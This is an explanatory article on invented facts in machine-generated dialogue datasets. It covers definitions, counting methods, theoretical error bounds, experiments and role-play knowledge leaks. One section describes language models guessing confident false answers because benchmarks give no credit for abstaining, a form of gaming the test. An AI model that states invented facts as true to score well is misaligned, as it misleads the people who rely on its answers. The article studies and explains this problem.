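# Invented facts in machine-generated dialogue, and how they are checked before the data is released

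## What counts as an invented fact in a generated dialogue

A generated dialogue dataset is a collection of conversations written entirely or mostly by a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Asked for a chat between a nurse and a worried parent, for example, the model will write both sides. University groups and companies produce thousands of these chats, and other researchers use them to train new models to converse or to test existing ones. The speakers and the conversation are made up, but many of the statements are about the real world, and some of those are false, such as a percentage that nobody measured or a quotation from a speech that nobody gave. Researchers call such a statement a hallucination, and some projects ask people to find and correct hallucinations before releasing the data.

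The main reason for generating dialogues is cost. The older method was to pay online workers to write them, which *DiscussLLM* (2025) describes as costly and labor-intensive. A common replacement is to give several copies of a model distinct personas and have them converse. *DialogueForge* (2025) describes growing demand for conversations between people and chatbots, for both training and evaluation.

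*Syn-TurnTurk* (2026) used five Qwen models to write two-person conversations in Turkish on topics drawn at random from a list of 79. The conversations include interruptions and silences, and are meant to teach other programs to recognize when a speaker is about to finish. For *Multi-SFT*, Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026) generated 48,001 everyday conversations in German, Spanish, French and Italian. They expanded simple commonsense relations from a database into short stories, had one model turn each story into a dialogue, and used a second to clean the result and filter out profanity. Two people then graded a sample of 50 conversations per language for quality, or about one in every 240 conversations.

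Release means putting the files on a public site such as Hugging Face or GitHub, usually with a licence that sets out what others may do with them. Anyone can then download copies, and the makers have no practical way to recall them. People also build new datasets from old ones. The full collection that Baiamonte and colleagues published combines 13 datasets, most of them reworked from earlier releases, so a false sentence can end up in later datasets whose makers may be less able to check it.

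How much an invented fact matters depends on the dataset's purpose. A wrong date probably does little harm in a dataset about the timing of Turkish speech. Counterspeech answers hateful or false statements with reasons and facts, so an error there does more harm. For this reason, Bonaldi, Dellantonio and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Machine Collaboration Approaches to Build a Dialogue Dataset for Hate Speech Countering*, told the reviewers of their dataset DIALOCONAN to check factual statements in model-written dialogues. Martone, Bonaldi and Guerini (2026), in *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation*, note that an earlier project on conspiracy theories gave its model no outside documents and got generic replies that often contained made-up information.

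### An example, and what in it is invented

This six-turn exchange is made up for illustration. A poster on a town forum writes that the council buys a new car for every refugee family that moves in. A counterspeaker replies that the rumour is unfair to people who have lost their homes, and that the United Nations Refugee Convention dates from 1951. The poster claims to have lived in the town for thirty years. The counterspeaker writes that Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union, reported in 2021 that 94% of refugee households own no car. The poster answers that statistics are worthless. In the sixth turn, the counterspeaker says that they work with refugee families every week and that Eurostat publishes its figures online for free.

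Eurostat is a real institution. The 2021 report and the 94% are not real.

| Kind of statement | Where it occurs | Invented fact? |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | The rumour is unfair (turn 2); statistics are worthless (turn 5) | No |
| Fiction allowed by the role | Thirty years in the town (turn 3); weekly work with refugee families (turn 6) | No |
| Deliberate falsehood | The council buys cars for refugees (turn 1) | No: the makers of the dataset asked for a rumour |
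| True fact | The Convention dates from 1951 (turn 2); Eurostat is the EU's statistical office (turn 4); its figures are free online (turn 6) | No |
| Invented fact | Eurostat reported in 2021 that 94% of refugee households own no car (turn 4) | Yes |

The rumour and the statistic are both false, so a program that only checked whether each sentence was true would flag both. But if a reviewer corrected the rumour, the counterspeaker would have nothing to answer, so anyone checking such a dialogue has to know which speaker is supposed to be wrong.

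Role fiction needs a different test. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) propose that judging whether a claim is invented always assumes a "reference world", a specified body of truths to check the claim against. In their example, a model receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and when a user asks for the address, it replies that Holmes is fictional and has none. The reply is right about the real world but wrong according to the passage. In the forum exchange, the counterspeaker's job belongs to the world of the dialogue and there is no record to check it against, whereas the Eurostat figure can be checked against a real office's publications. A role can also include a checkable claim about a real organisation, as it would if the counterspeaker had claimed to work for the Red Cross and to have housed 400 families there last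 year.

Liu and colleagues also allow three verdicts on a claim (true, false and unknown), and count a text as hallucinated only if at least one claim in it is false. It is false that Eurostat reported the 94% figure, but perhaps nobody has measured whether 94% of refugee households own no car, so the figure without the attribution might be judged unknown. A wider definition seems safer for data about to be published, since later readers cannot tell an unsupported figure from a well-founded one. Hallucination, or invented claim, therefore means here a statement that a model presents as fact and that is false or has no support.

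Other researchers define "hallucination" differently, which affects how many they count. Some prefer "fabrication", or "confabulation", a clinical term for false accounts that fill gaps in memory without intent to deceive. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Kim and colleagues want to restrict the term to errors stated with confidence. Under their definition, a counterspeaker's "I'm not sure, but maybe 94%" would not count as a hallucination, even though the figure would be just as wrong.

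### Factuality and faithfulness

A reviewer can check a claim for factuality, meaning whether it is true, or for faithfulness, meaning whether a particular document supports it. Suppose the model had written the counterspeaker's turns from a one-page leaflet on refugee law that gives the date of the Convention but doesn't mention Eurostat or cars. The remark that Eurostat publishes its figures free of charge would be true but not faithful to the leaflet. If the leaflet had misprinted the Convention's date as 1961 instead of 1951 and the model had copied it, that claim would be faithful to the leaflet but false.

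Both cases appear in the literature. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied programs that condense a news article into one sentence. One program summarised an article about the London mayoral race and added the year of the election, 2016, which was correct but not in the article. For the opposite case, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, imagine a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. A user asks where the games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. They class this answer as a hallucination, even though it is true, because it contradicts the document, and they would count "Mars" as faithful.

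When Maynez and colleagues had annotators read machine-generated summaries of 500 BBC articles, however, over 90% of the material with no basis in the article was wrong. The programs were weak by current standards, and a news summary has little room for opinion or small talk, so the figure should not carry over to dialogue. But it suggests that it is reasonable to look more closely at a statement that has no source.

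Researchers disagree about whether factual errors should count as hallucinations. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, recognises both "factuality hallucination", a conflict with world knowledge, and "faithfulness hallucination". Bang and colleagues object to the first term and would reserve "hallucination" for output that conflicts with the user's input or the model's training text. In their view, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 and which says the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo is out of date but has not hallucinated. The distinction helps model developers because the two faults call for different remedies, but it is less useful to someone reviewing a dataset, who usually cannot see the training data and would want to correct the Tokyo answer either way.

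### The BEGIN categories

Much of the research on dialogue measures faithfulness with labels derived from BEGIN, the Benchmark for Evaluation of Grounded Interaction. Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021) built it from about 12,000 machine-written turns in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*. Annotators saw a document, the previous turn and the machine's response, and judged whether the document supported everything in the response. In a pilot, the researchers tried to label unsupported additions, contradictions of the document and off-topic remarks separately, but they found the boundaries too hard to define and used one label for all three. The instructions for that label cover "false information, unverifiable information, and personal stories/opinions".

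A finer version has five labels. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, who used it to audit existing dialogue datasets, define them as follows:

- Entailment: the document supports everything in the turn.
- Hallucination: nobody could fully verify the turn from the document, even if it is true. Opinions, feelings and personal experiences fall under this label. In one of their examples, a speaker with a document about time-travel stories names a Harry Potter film as a personal favorite.
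- Partial hallucination: the document supports one part of the turn and leaves another part unsupported.
- Generic: the turn is vague and conveys no factual information, as with "Sounds good".
- Uncooperative: the document supports the turn, but the turn does not fit the conversation. In their example, someone who cannot find a job asks what the other speaker does, and receives a definition of marketing.

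Under these labels, all three of the counterspeaker's replies in the forum exchange with the correct leaflet count as wholly or partly hallucinated, although only one contains anything false. The first reply is a partial hallucination because it joins an opinion to a date that is in the leaflet. The second, with the Eurostat figure, is a hallucination, and so is the third, which consists of a personal experience and a true fact from outside the leaflet. If a reviewer deleted the invented statistic and kept the correct description of Eurostat, all three replies would still count as wholly or partly hallucinated. With the misprinted leaflet, a reply consisting only of the wrong year would be labelled "entailment".

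BEGIN is still a reasonable scheme for some uses. If a customer-service program should speak only from a manual, anything it says that isn't supported by the manual is an error. But a "hallucination rate" based on these labels is the rate of unsupported turns, which can be far higher than the rate of false ones, or lower if the source document contains errors.

### Claims, turns and dialogues

Even reviewers who agree on which statements are invented can report very different rates, because they count different things. An atomic claim is the smallest piece of a sentence that can be true or false by itself. A turn is one speaker's contribution, and a dialogue is the whole exchange. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, count by claim:

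hallucination rate = hallucinated claims ÷ extracted and verifiable claims

The counterspeaker in the example makes four verifiable claims about the real world: the date of the Convention, what Eurostat is, what it reported in 2021, and that its figures are free. One of the four is invented, so the rate by claim is 25%. The invented claim appears in one of the counterspeaker's three turns, so the rate by turn is 33%, or 17% if the poster's turns are counted too. The rate by dialogue is 100%.

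The number of claims depends on how finely someone splits the sentences. If "Eurostat reported it" and "94% of refugee households own no car" count as separate claims, and a reviewer rejects both, the share of rejected claims rises to two in five. Liu and colleagues treat this as a design choice that evaluators should disclose.

The hallucination rate depends on whether answers or whole dialogues are counted. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, labelled 400 conversations that people had with chatbots in 2023, each with two questions and two answers. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was incorrect or inconsistent with the conversation or the user's request. They found that 251 of the 800 answers (31.4%) were hallucinated, and 163 of the 400 dialogues (40.8%) contained at least one hallucinated answer. Only 157 of the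 251 conflicted with facts about the world, so counting only those would lower the rate to about 20% of answers.

When errors are counted by dialogue, the rate also depends on the dialogue's length. If each reply independently has a probability *p* of containing an invented claim, a dialogue with *n* replies contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At *p* = 10%, that is 19% for two replies and 34% for four, although the model is no less accurate in the longer dialogue. Real errors are not independent, however. For the conversations that Ren and colleagues labelled, the formula gives 53% of dialogues with a hallucination, but they found 40.8%, because both answers were hallucinated in 88 of the 163 affected dialogues. The rate by dialogue therefore cannot be calculated from the rate by turn alone.

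## Why language models state facts they do not know

The invented Eurostat figure in the forum exchange looks like a real one, with an agency, a year and a percentage. A language model learns such forms in pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The text contains thousands of sentences in which a percentage follows "Eurostat reported that", but the right percentage for a particular question may appear in one document or in none. If the model has not learned the number, it still has to assign probabilities to the possible next words, and most of the probability goes to other numbers that would fit the sentence.

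In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three are valid dates, but they are wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

They argue that pretraining leads to some false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true, and that later training fails to remove all of them because the usual tests reward guessing.

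### A lower bound on errors

The argument about pretraining compares writing statements with sorting them. Imagine a pile of statements. Half are true and come from the same sources as the training text, though the model may not have seen them. The other half are plausible but false, and somebody has picked them at random. Kalai and colleagues call the job of sorting this pile "Is-It-Valid". Any language model can do it: accept each statement to which the model gives a probability above some cutoff, and reject the rest. They prove that a model which sorts badly also writes false statements, unless it is badly calibrated:

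err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model's output is false.
- err_iiv is the share of the pile that the model sorts wrongly when the cutoff is 1/|E|.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements that the model could plausibly write. If the model is answering questions, they are the numbers of valid and false answers to one question.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's own output that lies above the cutoff and the share of real text that does.

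The proof treats statements above and below the cutoff separately. The model produces each false statement above the cutoff with probability greater than 1/|E|, but that statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the pile, so it adds at least twice as much to the writing error as to the sorting error. Below the cutoff, the sorting errors are true statements that the model rates too low. A calibrated model writes statements from this region about as often as they appear in real text. But each true statement there has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E| of the output. The rest of what the model writes from this region must be false.

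Suppose users ask a model for the birthdays of 1,000 people, each equally often, and it has learned 800 of them. For the other 200, it gives each day of the year a probability of 1/365. Each question has 364 false answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the cutoff is 1/364. The 800 learned dates are above the cutoff. The other 200 true dates fall just below it, so the model rejects them along with the false ones. They make up 20% of the true half of the pile, or 10% of the whole, so err_iiv is 10%. Since 80% of the model's output and 80% of real text lie above the cutoff, δ is zero. The bound is 20% minus 2/364, or about 19.5%. The model's actual error rate is 19.9%, because a random date is right once in 365 tries.

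Now suppose the model outputs "I don't know" for the 200 people instead. It still rejects their true dates, so err_iiv stays at 10%. But all of its output now lies above the cutoff, compared with 80% of the real text, which always gives the date. That raises δ to 20% and pushes the bound below zero, and the model makes no errors.

A model can therefore escape the bound by abstaining, but only by giving up calibration, which pretraining encourages. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. Pretraining penalises a model more heavily the less probability it gave to the text that came next. Kalai and colleagues show that whenever δ is not zero, scaling the probabilities above the cutoff up or down would reduce this penalty, so a well-trained model should end up with a small δ.

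The bound therefore applies to base models, which have gone through pretraining only. Chatbots have also gone through post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before this stage and worse calibration after it. For a chatbot, the theorem explains where false statements come from but sets no useful minimum on how many remain. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, because a program with a fixed list of answers, a calculator and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate.

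Adding "I don't know" to the training text is not enough to prevent these errors, since the theorem already allows for such text. One explanation is that people who write "I don't know her birthday" are reporting gaps in their own knowledge. A model that imitates them learns how often people write this, which has little to do with the gaps in its training.

### Facts that appear only once

Alan Turing found a way to estimate how common the facts missing from a training text are, even though nobody can list them. The chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is roughly the share of past observations whose kind appeared only once. Suppose a text mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of two little-known people once each. Then about two in ten further mentions should concern someone new.

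Kalai and colleagues use this estimate for what they call arbitrary facts, where each answer is independent of the others and no pattern helps. Let N be the number of training examples and sr, the singleton rate, the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

where |E| is the smallest number of false answers to any question. Their rule of thumb is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The full formula guarantees less than that unless the dataset is very large. With a million examples, the term containing N takes away almost 12 percentage points, which leaves a minimum of under 8% even for a perfectly calibrated model. With 100 million examples it takes away about 1.5 points, and the minimum is 18%. They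 also prove that some calibrated model can keep its error rate close to sr (at most about 20.1% in the larger case), so the rule of thumb is about right for big datasets.

The number of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how many similar facts the model never saw. The model does not necessarily get the facts that appear once wrong, since it may have memorised them. This fits with models rarely getting a country's capital wrong, because every capital appears many times in the training text. Many of the figures that would help a counterspeaker, such as car ownership among refugees in one region, probably appear rarely, like the birthdays in obituaries.

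This account does not easily explain invented references. Scholars list the same article on web pages, on CVs and in other articles, so few references should be singletons, yet models are known for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself is at fault, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. That is plausible, but it means that a model may still invent facts about a topic with a low singleton rate.

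In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested how errors relate to singletons, the facts that appear only once in the training data. They trained very simple models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing actors, directors and years. As they raised the share of singletons from 0 to 100%, the share of false records in the output rose from about 0 to about 50%. They found the same tendency in small neural networks trained on made-up biographies.

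The researchers then deliberately damaged the calibration by repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training. In T5-Small, hallucination fell by about 40%. In two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, while repetition at the start reduced it by 8–10%. The results support the direction of the theory, but these models are tiny by current standards and the facts had a fixed format. Kalai and Santosh Vempala, who proved the first version of the theorem in 2024, reviewed the paper.

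More training text will not necessarily solve the problem. In one form of the 2024 theorem, the bound weakened as the text grew, so a large enough text might still have eliminated hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026) close this gap in *Innovation*. They define a model's innovation as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training text, and they prove that a model that innovates will, with high probability, also hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. Their proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model can learn a rule and apply it to new cases.

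### What random sampling adds

The bounds concern probabilities, which a program must then turn into text. It usually picks each word at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and adds it to the text before picking the next. Because the choice is random, the same question can produce three different birthdays.

Picking words at random can cause an error even when the model has learned the fact. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 90% to 1951 as the year of the Refugee Convention and 10% to 1961. If 1,000 generated dialogues mention the year, about 100 will contain the wrong one. A program that always took the most probable word would avoid these errors, but only because the model ranks the right answer first. If the model has not learned a person's birthday and rates all 365 days about equally, always taking the top one will almost certainly give a wrong date. It will also give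 the same date each time, which may make the answer look more reliable.

Most systems have a setting called temperature that makes the choice more or less random. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the probability of the wrong year in this example falls from 10% to about 1%, and at 2 it rises to 25%. People who generate datasets have some reason to avoid low settings, because they make the dialogues more alike.

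Each word also constrains the ones after it. Once the model has written "Eurostat reported in 2021 that", most natural continuations include a figure, whether or not the model has learned one. Errors can build up from one turn to the next in a similar way. But Kalai and colleagues do not think that writing word by word is the root of the problem, since their bound applies to any model that fits the distribution of its training text, however it produces its output.

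### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain whenever it is unsure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that the tests developers use to compare models have kept this from happening more. Their *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, revises an earlier version of the argument.

Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, while abstaining scores zero. Even a randomly guessed birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, so a model that always guesses will do at least as well as an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when unsure. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".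 The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

A test can discourage answers whose probability of being right is below *t* by deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 75%, the deduction is three points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should give it. One with a 60% chance scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain.

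Penalties of this kind are an old idea. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the scoring, so that a model can guess when guessing is wanted and abstain when it isn't. They tried this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model and instructions | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
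| o4-mini, scoring not stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told that only correct answers earn credit | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told that only correct answers earn credit | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without the scoring rule, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini scores slightly higher when the rule is applied.

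In another experiment, the researchers had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, but it also cut correct ones from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change. When the questions included the scoring rules, the same kind of check raised the scores of all four models.

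These experiments show that accuracy scores favour models that guess. They are weaker evidence that the scores cause the guessing, because Kalai and colleagues did not test whether a model trained under different rules would hallucinate less. In its summary of the 2025 paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Telling the models how they would be scored was also not enough to produce good behaviour. When the questions offered 75% or 90% of a point for abstaining, which creates the same incentives as deducting three or nine points for an error, all four models scored lower without the double check than they would have by never answering.

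### Whether a model can tell what it knows

The proposed remedy works only if something inside the model distinguishes the facts it has learned from those it has not. In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that transformers, the design behind most current language models, have no such mechanism. A transformer always computes a next word, and on their account its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in text, not whether the model has learned a fact. Better scoring might train it to produce "I don't know" in some contexts, but this would be one more pattern, unrelated to whether the model has learned the fact in question. They recommend an external program, called a Licensing Oracle, that checks each claim against a structured database and forces the model to abstain if the claim fails. They report that it prevented all false answers in their own tests.

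Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that a model cannot compare its sentences with the world, and an outside check can catch errors that no change in scoring would. But a model can abstain usefully without detecting falsehood itself, as long as it has some signal that tends to be present when it is wrong. The SimpleQA figures suggest that GPT-5-mini has one. Without the scoring rule, it was right on 43% of the questions it answered. With the rule, it attempted a further 61.7% of all the questions, nearly all that remained, but its correct answers rose by only 5.8 percentage points, a success rate of about 9% on the extra attempts. The comparison is rough because some answers may have changed between the two runs, but if the model had been abstaining at random, the two success rates should have been about the same.

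Researchers have also looked for such signals inside models. In March 2025 Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traces how groups of internal features work together in one of its Claude models. A feature is a pattern of activity that tends to appear with a particular concept. The researchers found a mechanism that separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones and determines whether the model answers a factual question or says it does not know. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Claude declines unfamiliar questions by default, and "known entity" features override the refusal, sometimes incorrectly.

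The name of the basketball player Michael Jordan activates these features, and the model has learned many facts about Jordan, so the answer is likely to be right. The name of Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, may be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even if the model lacks the fact the user wants. Anthropic's researchers call such failures "misfires". The Eurostat claim might be a similar case, in which the model recognized the agency but had not learned the figure. That is a guess, because the experiments concerned questions about named people, and a model writing a dialogue is not answering a question in the ordinary sense.

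Other researchers have shown that such signals affect a model's behavior. By adjusting them directly in a chat model, they could make it invent answers about unknown names or refuse to answer questions about known ones. This is evidence that a transformer has some internal representation of what it knows, although a signal of familiarity is only a rough guide to whether a particular claim is right.

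Some newer work looks for signals of particular kinds of error. *HalluSAE* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features, about 131,000 in this case. Some features are associated with wrong numbers, and others with one name replacing another. Both are common types of invented fact, so such features might eventually help pick out sentences for a reviewer to check. But dataset makers who use a commercial model through its provider's website or programming interface usually cannot see this activity, so they would need the provider to supply the signal.

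### Which causes training can reduce

Training can reduce several of these causes. Post-training makes models less likely to repeat the conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in pretraining text. Training a model to use a better method can also eliminate some errors. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason in writing before answering, spelled the word out and correctly found one. Training can also make a model abstain more often, as the difference between GPT-5-mini and o4-mini suggests, and better internal signals of familiarity would presumably make the abstentions more accurate.

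Further training on the same text cannot supply a fact that is missing from it. The model can only learn to leave the fact out. A search engine can fill many of the gaps. Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucination, but they note that a model still gains from guessing when the search finds nothing and the test gives no credit for admitting this. Some facts also cannot be found by anyone, such as the birthday of someone who has never made it public.

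Abstention is harder to apply to generated dialogue than to a quiz. Kalai and colleagues make an exception for fiction, where a user wants the model to make things up, and a generated dialogue is partly fiction. The model that writes the counterspeaker's last reply is supposed to invent a job with refugee families but leave out any statistic it has not learned.

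## What conversation adds to the problem

Models make errors in both quiz answers and dialogues because their training has gaps and tests reward guessing, but conversation adds other causes. A model learns to chat from people who seldom name a source, and it has to take on a persona. It also bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, including its own mistakes and its partner's.

### Imitating people who talk without sources

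Before language models could write whole datasets, researchers trained dialogue models on conversations between paid online workers. In one widely used collection, Wizard of Wikipedia, a worker playing the "wizard" received source passages of about 27 words to draw on while chatting. In 2022 Dziri and colleagues checked how closely such workers had kept to their passages. Two linguists judged 200 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia and found that 19.7% had no support in the passage and another 42.3% had only partial support, a total of 62%. Four crowd workers then judged 4,000 replies and put that total at 74.4%.

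With 200 replies, the sampling error is about seven points either way, so chance does not easily explain the gap between the two totals. The crowd workers may have been stricter. They also agreed with one another less than the linguists did. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.75, compared with 0.89 for the linguists. Longer passages did not seem to help, as the linguists' totals were 66.5% and 63.9% in two other collections with passages of 215 and 300 words, respectively.

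Under the BEGIN-based labels the judges used, a true remark counts as unsupported if it comes from outside the passage, so these figures don't measure how often remarks were false. In Wizard of Wikipedia, 50.9% of the unsupported content was what the audit calls disclosure, meaning opinions, feelings and personal experiences. Much of the rest was added facts, which could be true or false.

Dziri and colleagues also trained three models on each collection, and the same linguists judged 200 replies from each model. These are the results for Wizard of Wikipedia, with generic replies left out:

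| Who wrote the replies | Wholly or partly unsupported | Supported, but does not fit the conversation | Supported and fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers (training data) | 62.0% | 8.5% | 24.1% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 3.6% | 11.7% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 7.1% | 12.7% |
| CTRL | 36.0% | 42.0% | 19.5% |

GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, amplified the workers' habits. Replies with no support at all rose from 19.7% among the workers to 66.0% for the model. Dziri and colleagues suggest several reasons, including random sampling and too much reliance on the words already written, but did not test these explanations. CTRL, a version of GPT-2 trained with extra markers that steer it toward objective, supported statements, had by far the lowest total. However, it often copied long stretches of the passage whether or not they answered the other speaker, and it produced fewer good replies than the workers. On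 the other two collections, CTRL's share of unsupported replies was about the same as the workers'.

These models are weak by current standards, and dataset makers now usually prompt a general chatbot instead of training a model on one collection, so the amount of amplification is a poor guide to current systems. CTRL's difficulty seems more likely to persist, since much of what makes a chat sound natural doesn't come from a source text. For FaithDial, a later dataset, people corrected the Wizard of Wikipedia replies instead.

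### Speaking as someone else

A role often requires a model to invent. When GPT-2 and DoHA departed from the passage, they relied mainly on disclosure, which covers both opinions and personal experiences, and they used it more than the workers had. CTRL, whose training discouraged pronouns, mostly added unsupported facts instead. These results are direct evidence that models imitate personal talk, but because disclosure includes opinions, the audit does not show how often a model claimed to have lived through something.

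A model playing a character can also show knowledge the character would not have. *Character-LLM* (2023), an early project on training models to play particular people, used the term "character hallucination" for knowledge that does not fit a character's identity or era, as when a medieval monk explains how vaccines work. The researchers trained their models on scenes in which another character keeps asking about such things and the model's character responds with bewilderment. They report that a small set of these scenes was enough for the behavior to carry over to new questions.

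A model might have a character state a fact the character doesn't know, either because it has misjudged what the character knows or even though it has judged this correctly. *CHARM* (2026), a test of role play across cultures, measures the two failures separately. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) found that most models judge correctly and write the fact anyway.

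In one of Zhang's scenes, a character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that there is a mirror in the warehouse. The model's input contains the Spanish sentence and a list of the languages the character knows. A companion then asks what the mechanics said. To correct for lucky guesses, Zhang paired each scene with a twin that had a different object and place, then subtracted the share of replies that named the twin's details from the share that named the scene's own. Across 11 models with downloadable weights, this net rate was 67 percentage points for speech in a language the character did not know and 72 points for speech the character could not hear. One character complained of not understanding a word, then added that it was something about the parking lot. When asked separately what the character could understand, ten of the 11 models answered correctly for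 at least 87% of scenes, but the net rate was just as high in the scenes where they answered correctly.

Most commercial models did much better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 had leak rates of one point or less, and Claude Opus 5.5 had no more than 5.4, although Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 36 in one condition. Some of the good results depended on incidental details of the input. Changing only the layout of the scene data raised Gemma-4-31B's rate from 0 to 62 points, and a combination of changes raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0 to 21. Dataset makers who have tested one prompt should probably reword it and test again.

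The leaked facts are true within the scene, so a reviewer who looks only for false statements would miss them. Invented facts are more worrying when a role calls for knowledge the model lacks. A doctor in a dialogue may have to name a dose, and a counterspeaker who works with refugee families may seem more convincing if they cite a percentage. Such roles plausibly lead the model to invent more, since experts in the training text often give precise figures. Zhang's scenes cannot test this, because they supply every fact the character might mention.

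### Answering with sources

The closest evidence on expert roles comes from HalluHard, a test that Fan and colleagues published in February 2026. It requires the model to support its factual claims with citations, as an expert might, but does not assign it a character. The test has 950 opening questions on law, academic research, medical guidelines and programming. After the first and second answers, another model playing the user asked a follow-up question, so each conversation had three answers.

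A judging program then extracted the cited claims, and the researchers sampled up to five per answer. For each claim, the program searched the web in up to five rounds and retrieved the text of the sources, including PDFs. It marked the claim as hallucinated if the source did not exist as cited or did not fully support it. An older checker, SAFE, relied on short search-engine snippets, which can miss evidence deep in a document. Programming answers rarely have citations, so the program judged the whole answer, looking for packages and functions that do not exist. Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims by hand. The program agreed with their joint verdict on whether the source supported the claim in 87.9% of cases, while the students agreed with each other in 92.5%.

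The strongest configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had an average hallucination rate of 30.2%, compared with 60.0% without search. GPT-5.2 in thinking mode, where it reasons before answering, had rates of 38.2% with search and 53.8% without. When Opus answered research questions with search, only 7.0% of its claims had a faulty reference, but 29.5% lacked support in the source. It usually cited a real document but often got the contents wrong, an error that a reviewer would miss by checking only that the document exists.

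These rates don't measure how often claims are false either, since a true claim counts as hallucinated if the model gives the wrong year for the source. Fan and colleagues also chose questions that call for little-known facts. The figures are probably too high for current models. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 have successors, including the Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol that Zhang tested, and newer models did better within the same family. Without thinking or search, GPT-5 had a rate of 71.8% and GPT-5.2 had 58.8%.

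### Errors that carry over into later turns

In law, research and medicine, the hallucination rate rose as the HalluHard conversations went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models generating each answer from the whole conversation, including their earlier mistakes. As evidence, they counted how many wrong references from the first answers to research questions reappeared later. The share ranged from 3.7% for DeepSeek-Reasoner (16 of 433) to 20.5% for GPT-5.2 (34 of 166). In programming, the rate fell. Those conversations tended to start with a broad request to build something and narrow to fixing one function, which left less room for invented code.

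The models did not repeat most of their wrong references, so repetition alone probably does not explain the rise in errors. An earlier error can still mislead a model that never repeats it. The later questions may also have been harder, since a narrower question about a court case usually requires a more obscure fact.

A cleaner test is to keep the later turn the same and vary the number of earlier mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this with long step-by-step tasks in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the next steps were, especially in larger models. But the accuracy of Qwen3 thinking models at turn 100 stayed stable however many errors came before.

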